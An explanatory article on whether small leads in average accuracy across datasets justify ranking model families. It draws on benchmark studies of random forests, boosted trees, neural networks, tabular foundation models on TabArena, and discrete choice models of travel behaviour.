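# Average prediction accuracy across datasets, and what it can show about which model family is better

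## What an average over datasets reports and what it leaves out

A prediction model uses facts about a case, such as a traveller's age, income and distance from work, to guess an outcome, such as whether that person will drive. To find out which kind of model predicts best, researchers often run many models on many datasets, average the results for each kind, and rank the kinds by their averages. The top kind may lead by only a few percentage points. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long asked whether such a small lead is a reason to prefer one kind of model, and the answer depends a good deal on what the average leaves out.

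### From predictions to one number per family

In this report, a dataset is one prediction task with its own examples and outcome. A single survey can supply several datasets. For example, the same household interviews might be used to predict how people travel and, as a separate task, how many cars they own. Accuracy is the share of unseen examples whose outcome a model predicts correctly. It excludes the examples the model learned from, because a flexible model can memorise them.

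Researchers usually get unseen examples through cross-validation. In the five-fold version, a researcher cuts the dataset into five parts, trains the model on four of them, measures its accuracy on the fifth, repeats this until every part has served once as the test, and averages the five results. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks for comparing models) of methods for data in tables. It instead uses five random splits of each dataset, about half for training and half for testing, with the same splits for every model. Either way, the accuracy of one model on one dataset is already an average.

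A model family is a group of models built on the same principle, such as neural networks, random forests or boosted trees. A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data, and combines their votes. A boosted tree model adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A member of a family is a single version with a particular size, settings and software.

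The results of a benchmark form a table with a row for each model and a column for each dataset. Each cell here holds one accuracy, though the general form in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) allows several measures of quality per cell. To get one number per family, the researcher averages each row across the datasets and then averages the rows that belong to the same family. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) reduced 105 models of travel behaviour to 12 family averages this way. With three families of ten models each and twenty datasets, the averaging reduces 600 accuracies to three numbers. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026), which compares ten methods for predicting the time until an event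 such as a death or a machine failure, calls such summaries "a compression that obscures crucial method-level variation".

### Two leads of three points

An invented example shows what an average can leave out. Family B's accuracies, in per cent, are the same throughout, while family A's come in two versions.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family B | 50 | 75 | 55 | 60 |
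| Family A, first version | 53 | 78 | 58 | 63 |
| Family A, second version | 62 | 73 | 54 | 63 |

The mean gap, meaning the difference between the two families' averages, is 3 points for both versions of A. The paired differences, which compare the families on the same dataset, are +3, +3 and +3 in the first version, so A wins on every dataset. In the second they are +12, −2 and −1, so A wins by a lot on one dataset and loses by a little on the other two. Someone whose own problem resembles dataset 2 should choose A in the first case and B in the second, but they couldn't work out which case applies from the two averages alone.

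Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that when results are averaged, an excellent result on one dataset can make up for poor results on others, and a total failure on one can outweigh fair results on most of the others. Users sometimes want this, but Demšar thinks people more often prefer a model that does well on as many problems as possible.

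Demšar's own worked example shows a mild form of this. It compares a decision-tree program with and without a tuned setting on 14 datasets. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ordering of the cases and can be averaged in the same way as accuracy. The tuned version scores higher on ten datasets, lower on two and the same on two, and its mean lead is about 0.015. Gains of 0.063 and 0.047 on two datasets account for more than half of that lead. The median gain is 0.008, roughly half the mean. The mean therefore has the right sign here but is larger than the gain a user should typically expect.

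### The parts of an accuracy

Statisticians have a standard way to take such a table apart. They write every accuracy as a sum:

accuracy = overall mean + model effect + dataset effect + interaction + noise

or, for model i on dataset j,

Yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + dⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The overall mean μ is the average of the whole table. The model effect mᵢ is how far a model's average lies above or below μ. The dataset effect dⱼ is the same measure for a dataset, so an easy dataset has a large positive dⱼ. The interaction cᵢⱼ is how much higher or lower a model's accuracy is on a particular dataset than μ and those two effects predict. The noise eᵢⱼ comes from chance, mainly from the random split of examples into training and test sets.

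In the invented example, if we ignore noise, the overall mean is 61.5 and the model effects are +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B with either version of A. With the first version, the dataset effects are −10, +15 and −5, and every interaction is zero. With the second, the dataset effects are −5.5, +12.5 and −7, and the interactions are +4.5, −2.5 and −2 for A, with the opposite signs for B. For example, A's score of 62 on dataset 1 in the second version is 61.5 + 1.5 − 5.5 + 4.5.

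Subtracting one model from another on the same dataset shows why the distinction matters:

Y₁ⱼ − Y₂ⱼ = (m₁ − m₂) + (c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼ) + (e₁ⱼ − e₂ⱼ)

Subtracting one model's accuracy from the other's on the same dataset removes the dataset effect and leaves a constant gap, plus interaction and noise. When some tasks are much easier than others, a single model's accuracy varies across datasets mostly because of the dataset effects, while the paired difference varies only because of interaction and noise. In the example, family B's accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The paired differences have a standard deviation of zero against the first version of A and nearly 8 points against the second. The interactions cancel by construction when averaged over all the datasets in the table, so the mean gap does not reflect them.

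This cancellation requires every family to have a result on every dataset. Suppose family B had no result on dataset 2, perhaps because the computation took too long. Its average would drop to 52.5, and the first version of A would appear to lead by 10.5 points instead of 3, only because B's average left out the easy dataset.

Eugster fitted a decomposition of this kind in a 2011 dissertation on benchmark experiments, using six algorithms on 21 public datasets with two possible outcomes each. The dissertation reports error rates, which are subtracted from 100 here to give accuracies. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, had the highest mean accuracy at 89.00%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that draws a straight boundary, had the lowest at 79.89%. The effect of the hardest dataset lowered every algorithm's accuracy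 by 16.93 points. On that dataset, the interaction lowered the accuracy of support vector machines by another 6.52 points and raised that of discriminant analysis by 3.26. The fitted accuracies are therefore 89.00 − 16.93 − 6.52 = 65.55 for support vector machines and 79.89 − 16.93 + 3.26 = 66.22 for discriminant analysis, which is slightly ahead on this dataset despite being nine points behind on average.

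Dataset effects are the largest source of variation in accuracy in the benchmarks that have measured them. Zhao and colleagues squared the effects, added them up and computed each part's share of the total for 11 tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that can predict on a new table without training from scratch. Across 160 datasets, most of the variation in accuracy came from differences between datasets, and the interaction between model and dataset made up 2.28%. The 11 models' median accuracies range only from 89.0% to 90.5%, while LimiX-2's accuracy on the middle half of the datasets ranges from 78.9% to 97.5%. Adding five older configurations, including boosted trees, did not change this pattern for accuracy.

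Studies in other fields have found similar results with other measures. Dening and colleagues found that the C-index, a score for how well a method orders people by how soon an event will happen to them, typically varies little between methods on one dataset and much more across their 49 datasets. *AI Cartography* (2026) analyzes a public leaderboard of more than 4,000 language models and attributes 43 to 46% of the variance in scores to the benchmark and 4 to 6% to the model's architecture.

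The interaction can matter even though it accounts for only 2.28% of the squared variation. The square root of that share is about 0.15, so if accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points across the whole table, the interactions would typically amount to a little over 2 points, which is more than the range between the 11 medians. In the second version of the invented example, the datasets account for 86% of the squared variation, the interaction for 11% and the models for 2.5%, yet the interaction decides which model wins on two datasets out of three. The interaction should therefore be compared with the model effects, because the size of the dataset effects is largely irrelevant to which model is better.

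An analyst cannot separate noise from interaction in a table with a single run per cell. Zhao and colleagues used their five splits to do so, and they distinguish two kinds of noise. An easy test half raises all the models' scores together, so its effect cancels in the paired differences. Luck that favours one model on one split does not cancel, and some of it remains after averaging over the splits and looks like interaction. Correcting for this reduced the apparent interaction only slightly for accuracy, from 2.28% to 2.13%, but from 25.96% to 4.90% for one measure of how reliable a model's prediction intervals are. Without repeated runs, an analyst would have mistaken most of that chance variation for a real difference in which datasets suit each model.

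### Easy and hard datasets in one pool

Many studies plot all the accuracies of a model family together, and the resulting distribution is often multimodal, meaning that it has several peaks. This happens when the pool contains groups of accuracies with different centres, and here each group comes from one dataset or from a cluster of datasets of similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues attribute the peaks in their own plots to differences between datasets in how accurately any model could predict the outcome from the inputs given.

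If group k makes up a share wₖ of the pool and has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the pool has the mean μ = Σ wₖμₖ and the variance

σ² = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

When datasets fall into groups, the variance of a model's accuracy is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the group means. If a model scores around 55% on hard datasets and around 85% on easy ones, with equally many of each and a standard deviation of 4 points in each group, its mean accuracy is 70%. The variance is 16 + 225 = 241, nearly all of it from the difference between the groups, and the overall standard deviation is about 15.5 points. Two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same standard deviation show separate peaks when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Here the means are 7.5 standard deviations apart, so hardly any dataset gives an accuracy near 70%.

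With real scores too, the mean can fall in a range that contains no dataset's score. The untuned program in Demšar's table has a mean score of 0.805 over the 14 datasets, but none of its scores falls between 0.775 and 0.882. Five lie between 0.58 and 0.67, two are near 0.77, and seven are 0.88 or above.

A model that is 3 points better on every dataset moves both peaks up by 3 points and leaves the standard deviation at 15.5, so a completely consistent lead looks negligible beside the spread across datasets. The average also depends on the mix of easy and hard datasets. Raising the share of easy datasets from 50% to 60% lifts the mean from 70% to 73%, as much as switching to the better model would. The mix doesn't affect the gap in the example within one complete table, because every model is tested on the same datasets, but averages from different studies are not comparable unless their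 datasets are about equally hard.

### Whether error rates can be averaged at all

A more basic doubt is whether a point of accuracy means the same thing on every dataset. A rise from 50% to 53% removes 6% of a model's errors, while a rise from 95% to 98% removes 60% of them, yet the average counts the two rises equally. Demšar quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who wrote in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable" (measurable on one scale), and that it is therefore also debatable whether averaging them means very much.

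Taking paired differences first does not solve this problem. As Demšar notes, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the two means, so if points from different datasets do not belong on one scale, the differences don't either. Demšar allows an exception for related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals, where a point plausibly means much the same in each dataset.

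Averages over datasets were rare in the 1999 to 2003 papers that Demšar surveyed from a leading machine-learning conference. No more than 10% of the relevant papers in any year reported them. The practice has since become common enough that Dening and colleagues list mean scores among the typical summaries in their field. Jansen and colleagues take a position close to Webb's and advise against aggregating unless the problem supplies a natural way to do it. They add that the order of two models may reverse from one dataset to the next, and that a new sample of datasets could change the overall order.

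Three views of a lead of a few points are common among people who compute these averages. Some think the ranking holds, because the better family tends to stay ahead even as accuracies rise and fall with the difficulty of the dataset. Others think accuracies vary too much from one context to the next for a gap of a few points to support a ranking. Still others think the winner depends on the dataset, so few users need a single ranking.

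## The case that averages do support a ranking of model families

People who rank model families by average accuracy can accept that accuracies vary widely and that the best family differs from dataset to dataset. They argue that the ranking is useful for choosing a family before the dataset is known.

### The argument from expected accuracy

Suppose an analyst must commit to a method before the data arrive, perhaps because a study protocol has to name it in advance. If every extra correct prediction is worth the same, the analyst should take the family with the highest expected accuracy. This is its average accuracy over all the datasets that might turn up, with likelier datasets counting for more. If dataset j turns up with probability pⱼ, the expected gain from choosing family A over family B is

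expected gain = Σ pⱼ (Y_Aⱼ − Y_Bⱼ)

where Y_Aⱼ and Y_Bⱼ are the two accuracies on dataset j. When a benchmark's datasets are a random draw from the ones that might turn up, the mean gap is an unbiased estimate of this gain: it would be right on average over many such draws.

The formula has no term for spread. The invented family from the previous section beats its rival by 12 points on one dataset and loses by 2 and 1 points on the other two. A consultant who uses it for one project of each kind, with 1,000 cases in each, gets 120 more correct predictions than with the rival on the first project and 20 and 10 fewer on the others. The net gain is 90 correct predictions in 3,000 cases, or 3 points, even though the family loses on two of the three projects.

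The argument needs several assumptions:

- The analyst chooses before seeing the data. Someone who already has the data can try several families on it by cross-validation and keep the best.
- The analyst will use one family and won't combine several.
- Every point of accuracy has the same value, at every level and on every dataset.
- The benchmark's datasets are representative of the ones the analyst might face.
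- Every family has a result on every dataset, measured on examples that played no part in training or tuning.
- The members in the benchmark are the ones the analyst would run, with the same effort spent on tuning, and the families don't differ in cost or in other ways that matter to the analyst.

The lead does not have to be statistically significant. A scientist can withhold judgement when a lead could be due to chance, but the analyst has to choose a family. If the analyst has no other reason to prefer either one, the family ahead in the benchmark is the better bet, however small its lead. Even Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), who criticise averages on other grounds in *Lost in Aggregation*, consider them useful for choosing a robust default.

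### Random forests on 121 datasets

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014), which tested 179 models from 17 families on 121 datasets. Nearly all the datasets came from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine learning researchers had used for years. To avoid a biased selection, the team took almost everything in it except the very large datasets. The chosen datasets had between 10 and 130,064 examples and between 2 and 100 possible outcomes.

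A random forest had the best mean rank, 32.9 among the 179 models, and a mean accuracy of 82.0%. Another version of the same program had the highest mean accuracy, 82.3%. The best support vector machine reached 81.8%. The top-ranked forest's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.3 points across datasets, about 80 times its 0.2-point lead over the support vector machine.

This forest had the highest accuracy on only 12 of the 121 datasets, but on 102 of them its accuracy was more than 90% of the best achieved by any of the 179 models. Someone who has to choose a model without comparing several on their own data wants one like this, which is seldom far behind the best. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues went further and called the random forest "clearly the best family of classifiers".

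*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) disputed both the accuracies and the conclusion. For 102 of the datasets, the original team had tuned each model on half of the examples and then tested it on all of them, including the half used for tuning. This probably inflated the accuracy of models with settings to tune. The four test sets also overlapped. In the smallest dataset, which has ten examples, two each appeared in three of the four test sets and six appeared in none.

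Each model's average also left out any dataset on which it had crashed, so the averages covered different datasets. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the means for the top eight models on the datasets that all eight had completed. A neural network called a kernel extreme learning machine now came first with 81.84%. Three versions of the random forest followed with 81.78%, 81.58% and 81.32%, and the best support vector machine had 81.30%. The three forests were the same program with different wrappers and settings, yet the best and worst of them differed by almost half a point, while the worst was only 0.02 points ahead of the support vector machine.

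The original study's tests had not separated the top-ranked forest from the next seven models. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues argued that the forest won by larger margins than it lost by. Against the support vector machine, they reported winning margins that totaled 193.8 points and losing margins that totaled 139.8. Wainberg and colleagues found that these totals belonged to a different version of the forest. The correct totals were 220.4 and 219.6, a mean difference of about 0.007 points over 119 datasets.

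So the 2014 results don't show that random forests beat support vector machines. This hardly matters to the analyst choosing blind, because two families with the same expected accuracy are equally good choices. The results do support some other parts of the ranking. The top forest led C5.0, a boosted tree program, by 1.4 points and a committee of small neural networks by 2.6 points. Wainberg and colleagues confirmed both leads with a test that doesn't assume the paired differences are normally distributed. Even with a spread of more than 16 points in the forest's accuracy across datasets, leads this large would be unlikely if the models were equally good (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.02). The faulty tuning affects these comparisons too, though, because the forest was also tuned.

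### Random forests against logistic regression

Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, took the opposite approach and compared only two models on many datasets. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for outcomes with two values, adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The team planned the comparison like a clinical trial, with written rules for which datasets to include. From about 20,000 entries in OpenML, a public database, they kept 243 real datasets with two possible outcomes. They ran both models with default settings because they thought most applied researchers would use them that way. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset.

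The random forest had a mean accuracy of 85.4% and logistic regression 82.6%. The mean gap was 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 3.8, and the forest was ahead on 69% of the datasets. Where logistic regression was ahead, its lead was usually small. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 13.5 points across datasets, but the paired differences had a standard deviation of only 6.7 points.

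On the 67 datasets from medicine and the biosciences, the forest's lead was only slightly smaller than on the others. The forest did comparatively poorly on datasets with fewer than five inputs, so the overall mean is not a reliable guide for such data. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* reports a similar mean lead for the forest on 556 OpenML datasets, 0.061 in the area under the ROC curve, against 0.041 in the study by Couronné and colleagues. Many of the datasets may be the same in both studies.

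Couronné and colleagues also give a formula for how many datasets a comparison needs:

M ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ²

Here M is the number of datasets, σ is the spread of the differences and δ is the smallest mean gap worth detecting. The z terms are points on the bell curve. They add up to about 2.8 for the usual choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With the spread of 6.7 points that the team found, detecting a gap of 2.9 points takes about 42 datasets, and a gap of 1 point takes about 350. A large benchmark can therefore reliably detect a lead of three points, but not one of a few tenths of a point.

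Given the same spread σ, an analyst risks little by following a smaller benchmark. If the benchmark has M randomly drawn datasets and the true mean gap is δ, the better family comes out ahead with probability of about Φ(δ√M / σ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. With 20 datasets, this is 98% for a true gap of 3 points. It is only 63% for a gap of half a point, but a wrong choice then loses only half a point of accuracy. The expected loss is the size of the gap times the chance of a wrong choice, or 0.07 points in the first case and 0.18 in the second. With 20 datasets it never exceeds about a quarter of a point, whatever the true gap, because a wrong choice is likely only when the gap is small. This is probably the best reply to the complaint that small leads lack statistical significance, though it depends entirely on the datasets being a fair draw.

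### Trees against neural networks in 2022

By the early 2020s, neural networks dominated image and language tasks, and researchers were proposing new ones for tabular data every few months, claiming that most of them matched or beat tree-based models. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested such claims on 45 datasets. They excluded images, time series, artificial data, datasets with fewer than 3,000 examples and datasets on which a simple model did almost as well as a complex one. They also cut larger training sets to 10,000 examples and removed missing values.

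The researchers compared three tree-based models (a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees) with four neural networks. To be fair to models that need careful tuning, they tried about 400 random settings per model on each dataset, which took 20,000 hours of computing. The tree-based models were still more accurate after tuning, and they ran faster.

The averages behind this result are averages of rescaled accuracies. On each classification dataset, Grinsztajn and colleagues gave the best model a score of 1 and a model near the bottom a score of 0, and placed the others in between. If those two models have accuracies of 90% and 80%, a model with 88% scores 0.8. If they have accuracies of 84% and 80%, a model with 82% is also two points behind the best but scores 0.5. A point of accuracy therefore changes the average more on some datasets than on others, so the argument from expected accuracy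 doesn't apply exactly.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also explained part of the ranking, which an average alone can't do. By altering the datasets and seeing how the gap changed, they traced part of it to three weaknesses of the networks. Useless inputs harmed networks more than trees. Networks had trouble learning irregular patterns, in which the outcome jumps as an input changes. Some of them also treated a table the same way after its columns had been blended into new ones, although in most tables each column has its own meaning. These weaknesses give some reason to expect the ranking to hold on new datasets, as long as networks still have them.

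### How TabArena compares models

The main public ranking today is TabArena, which its maintainers update as new models appear. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. To be kept, a dataset had to come from a real prediction task, suit a random split into training and test examples, and have between 500 and 250,000 training examples. Only 12 of the datasets from the 2022 benchmark passed.

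The benchmark repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples and three times on larger ones, which gives 30 or 9 splits per dataset. Another cross-validation within each training part selects the settings, so the test examples are not used for tuning. This avoids the main fault that Wainberg and colleagues found in the 2014 study.

Most models appear in three versions. The default version uses the settings a model comes with. The tuned version uses the best of 201 configurations. The ensembled version combines predictions from several configurations, giving more weight to those that help most.

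TabArena doesn't rank models by average accuracy. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of its tasks have two possible outcomes, 8 have more than two and 13 ask for a number, and each kind has its own measure of error. The benchmark turns these results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should beat the second with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

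A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to winning ten contests for every one lost. Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a high rating does not by itself imply high expected accuracy. The leaderboard therefore also reports improvability, which measures how far a model falls short, on average, of the best model on each dataset, so lower is better.

In the first results, from June 2025, neither trees nor networks had a clear lead. After tuning and ensembling, the top three models were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and one boosted tree model, LightGBM. Without ensembling, another boosted tree model, CatBoost, came first. Tabular foundation models could not yet handle every dataset, but one of them, TabPFNv2, led by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it.

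Erickson and colleagues called the contest between boosted trees and deep learning "a false dichotomy", because a combination of all the models beat each model on its own. An analyst with enough computing time does not have to pick one family, and in 2025 combining several would have been the better choice.

### Current standings

Foundation models took over the whole leaderboard within months. In November 2025, Purucker, Cornu and colleagues introduced TabPFN-2.5, which handles up to 50,000 examples. They reported that it led TabArena, was well ahead of tuned trees and matched AutoGluon 1.4, a system that combines many models. TabICLv2, a foundation model from another group, followed in February 2026. The leaderboard in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from September by the company Prior Labs, covers all 51 datasets. It includes these results:

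| Model | Kind | Version | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | Default | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM | Foundation model | Default | 1780 | 6.1% |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Foundation model | Default | 1747 | 9.0% |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | Default | 1565 | 11.8% |
| RealMLP | Network trained from scratch | Tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | Tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 16.4% |
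| CatBoost | Boosted trees | Tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 16.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | Default | 1355 | 16.9% |
| RealMLP | Network trained from scratch | Default | 1217 | 19.8% |

TabPFN-3.5 should beat the best version of LightGBM about 93% of the time, according to the Elo formula. It is also 129 Elo points ahead of the strongest commercially usable version of AutoGluon, which had four hours to combine models. So the advantage of combining many models over picking one has shrunk or disappeared since 2025, at least on these datasets.

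The order among the foundation models is much less certain. The slower and more accurate version of TabPFN-3.5 wins 96% of the test splits against the best model that is not a foundation model, but only 57% against TabFM+, an extended version of its closest rival, TabFM. TabFM also has better improvability, despite its lower Elo. Newer models have since appeared. NVIDIA (2026) announced Kumo Tabular at the end of September, and in November *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) placed Amazon's Mitra-v2 first among single models. In the same month, *TabAbax* (2026) listed a leading group of six models or model series among 99 methods, and all six were foundation models.

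Many of the people behind these results have a stake in them. Several of TabArena's founders, including Erickson, Purucker and Frank Hutter, now work on TabPFN. The blogger mindfulmodeler, in *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)*, saw no sign of wrongdoing but would prefer an independent evaluation. Other groups have since ranked the families in the same order. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which tests a different foundation model on TabArena, puts the older TabPFN-3 246 Elo points ahead of LightGBM, close to the 227 in Prior Labs' results. Both comparisons use the same datasets, so evidence from other datasets is more informative.

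Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy itself on 160 datasets. All 11 foundation models had a better mean rank than XGBoost (another boosted tree model), RealMLP and an older statistical tree model, including the tuned versions. The top foundation models were largely the same as on TabArena, but several had swapped places. In *TabBioMed*, Ioannidis (2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and also found that foundation models were the strongest family. Trees and tuned networks were still highly competitive, and often did best when time or computing power was limited.

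The lead is less secure on data unlike TabArena's. BeyondArena, a separate benchmark, includes tasks in which the test cases come from a later period or from a new group, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. In the Prior Labs report, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned and ensembled networks trained from scratch do best on the later-period tasks, the new-group tasks and the largest datasets. When the team left out datasets with more than 100,000 examples, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on the later-period and new-group tasks. An analyst who expects such data would need an average over similar datasets, because TabArena's average does not estimate performance on them.

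### What the change of leader means for "trees" and "neural networks"

In 2022 the best evidence favored tree-based models over neural networks on typical tables, but by the end of 2025 the leading model was a tabular foundation model, which is a neural network. The 2022 averages could be correct and still not support a lasting claim about neural networks in general.

The benchmark used 45 datasets to represent the many that a user might face, and adding more would have made its estimate more precise. But more datasets would not have reduced the uncertainty about how well its four networks represented neural networks in general, including ones that nobody had built yet. The average estimated the expected accuracy of particular members of each family, tuned in a particular way, in 2022.

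The meaning of "trees" also changed over time. In 2014 a random forest beat the boosted tree program C5.0 by 1.4 points. TabArena sets its default random forest at 1000 Elo points, and default CatBoost now scores 355 points higher. The claim that trees lead was defensible in both 2014 and 2022, but an analyst relying on it would have chosen different models in each year.

The current ratings also suggest that dividing models into trees and networks is no longer the most useful way to group them. Among the tuned and ensembled models, RealMLP, the better of the conventional networks, leads LightGBM, the best of the boosted trees, by only 70 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of contests. With default settings the order reverses, and CatBoost leads RealMLP by 138 points. TabPFN-3.5 is also a neural network, but it leads the best version of RealMLP by 392 points, more than five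 times RealMLP's lead over LightGBM.

Pretraining is the most obvious explanation for that difference. The weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues found were in networks trained from scratch on each new table, whereas foundation models are pretrained, often on artificial tables. Pretraining may not account for the whole lead, because foundation models also differ in how they combine several predictions for each case. *FTFM* (2026) switched this step off for both its own foundation model and TabFM, and found no significant difference between them. Part of a model's rating can therefore come from a technique that other models could adopt.

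An analyst choosing a model today can still use the ranking. On small and medium-sized tables with no shift between training and test cases, a current foundation model has higher average accuracy than tuned boosted trees, and the lead is probably too large to be due to chance. This advice is based on the models available now, so it will need checking again as new ones are released.

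## The case that the spread is too large for a ranking

An analyst who has to pick a family without other evidence can reasonably choose the one with the higher average, even if the lead is small. Concluding that one family really predicts better takes stronger evidence, and some researchers doubt that averages provide it. Accuracies often vary by tens of points from one context to the next, while the family averages differ by only a few points, so a different choice of contexts might have produced a different order. The fullest version of this argument comes from transport research. Wang and colleagues made it informally in 2021, when they compared 105 models of travel behaviour, and then with a formal statistical model in the journal version, published in 2024.

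### Five datasets on how people travel

Transport planners have long predicted travel with discrete choice models. A model of this kind gives each option a utility, which is a score that depends on things like price and travel time, and turns the scores into probabilities. In the multinomial logit, the simplest kind, the probability that a person chooses option i is

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the utility of option i and the sum runs over all the options. The nested logit adds groups of similar options, and the mixed logit lets parts of the utility vary from person to person. Planners like these models partly because the weights show how much money travellers would give up to save an hour.

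Wang and colleagues tested one model of each kind against 102 other models from 11 families, including 15 neural networks, 23 boosting models and 2 random forests. Their data came from three surveys: a national household survey from the United States, a survey of trips that Londoners made between 2012 and 2015, and a survey that asked people in Singapore how they would travel in hypothetical situations. The models predicted how a person travels, the purpose of a trip, or how many cars a household owns. The American survey covers all three outcomes and the other two cover only how people travel, so this report counts five datasets.

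The team drew samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples from each dataset. The London survey has only 81,086 trips, so its largest sample used all of them, and the Singapore survey was too small for a third sample. That made 14 contexts, each one dataset at one sample size, and 1,470 possible combinations of model and context. The team completed 1,394 of these, because some models needed too much time or memory on the larger samples. With five-fold cross-validation, that made 6,970 runs.

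### The argument of 2021

Neural networks had the highest average accuracy, 57.79%, followed by random forests with 57.05% and boosting with 57.03%. Bagging, which combines models trained on random samples of the data, came next with 55.42%. Discrete choice models came seventh of the 12 families with 54.43%, 3.36 percentage points behind neural networks.

Single results varied far more than this. The best neural network result was 74.61%. The best discrete choice model result was 69.8%, which is 12 points above the neural networks' average. Most of this variation comes from the datasets. The best model on the London data averaged 76.58% across the sample sizes, while the best on American travel modes averaged 54.43%. As a result, the distribution of accuracies has several peaks for many families. Wang and colleagues did not run a statistical test on the family averages, but they concluded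 that "it would be difficult to reject the null hypothesis" that the families perform equally well.

A rough calculation shows why they expected this. Standard errors in the 2024 version imply that a single accuracy typically lies about 10 points from its family's average. Suppose each family had results from five datasets of its own, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the mean gap would then be

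√(10²/5 + 10²/5) ≈ 6.3 points

and a gap of 3.36 points would be only about half a standard error. Two equally good families would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time.

Both families in the benchmark were tested on the same five datasets, so an easy dataset raised both averages. This calculation instead treats each family as if it had datasets of its own. A test on the paired differences could give a different result from the same accuracies.

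### The order of the models was steadier than their accuracies

The 2021 paper contains evidence against a purely sceptical reading. Its abstract describes the relative ranking of the models as "highly stable", even though their accuracies vary a lot. LogitBoost, a boosting model, came first on all five datasets, and the three discrete choice models placed no higher than 34th of 105 on any of them. The paper also recommends neural networks, ensembles and random forests as starting points for future work, which is a practical ranking of families.

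LogitBoost's lead may be partly an artefact of how tied votes were counted. It scored 66.1% on trip purpose, seven points more than the runner-up, a surprisingly large margin for a fairly simple method. According to Tuszynski's *Prediction Based on LogitBoost Classification Algorithm*, a widely used version for the programming language R returns no label when the votes for two outcomes tie. Leaving out those cases would probably inflate the accuracy, because ties tend to occur on hard cases. It is not known how the travel study counted them, so this is only a reason for caution about LogitBoost. Gradient boosting, another member of the family, was among the top six on every dataset.

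The clearest exception to the stable order involves sample size. The table compares the accuracy of the multinomial logit with that of a large neural network (five layers of 200 neurons each), averaged over the datasets available at each size.

| Examples | Large network | Its rank | Multinomial logit | Its rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.4% | 57th | 52.7% | 50th | −1.3 |
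| 10,000 | 59.4% | 14th | 55.2% | 67th | +4.2 |
| 100,000 | 62.6% | 5th | 55.8% | 73rd | +6.8 |

The large network has many weights to estimate, so with only a few hundred training examples it fits both chance patterns and real ones. The logit has far fewer weights, so it gets close to its best performance with few examples, and more data hardly help it after that. The last row leaves out Singapore, so the gains from 10,000 to 100,000 examples partly reflect a different mix of datasets.

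The same reversal appears between whole families when the models' probabilities are scored instead of their single best guesses. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023), a manuscript whose final version was published in 2024, used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. With 1,000 examples, the discrete choice models averaged 0.121 and the networks 0.128. With 10,000, the discrete choice models averaged 0.115 and the networks 0.107. The largest networks caused the poor average on small samples, since a network with one layer of 30 neurons beat all three discrete choice models at 1,000 examples.

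Because the reversal follows sample size, it is systematic rather than random, and an analyst who knows how much data is available can use it to choose a model. It is therefore better evidence that the winner depends on the dataset than that no ranking is possible.

### The tournament model of 2024

For the published version, Wang and colleagues set up a statistical model of contests between pairs of results. The result with the higher accuracy wins. Each entrant m has an intrinsic predictive value xₘ plus a random part, and under a standard assumption about the random parts, the probability that entrant 0 beats entrant 1 is

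P(0 beats 1) = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

This is a multinomial logit with two options. It is also the Elo formula on a different scale, with a difference of 1 in x equal to about 174 Elo points. The predictive value depends on the entrant's family and on its context:

xₘ = β_F + γ′zₘ

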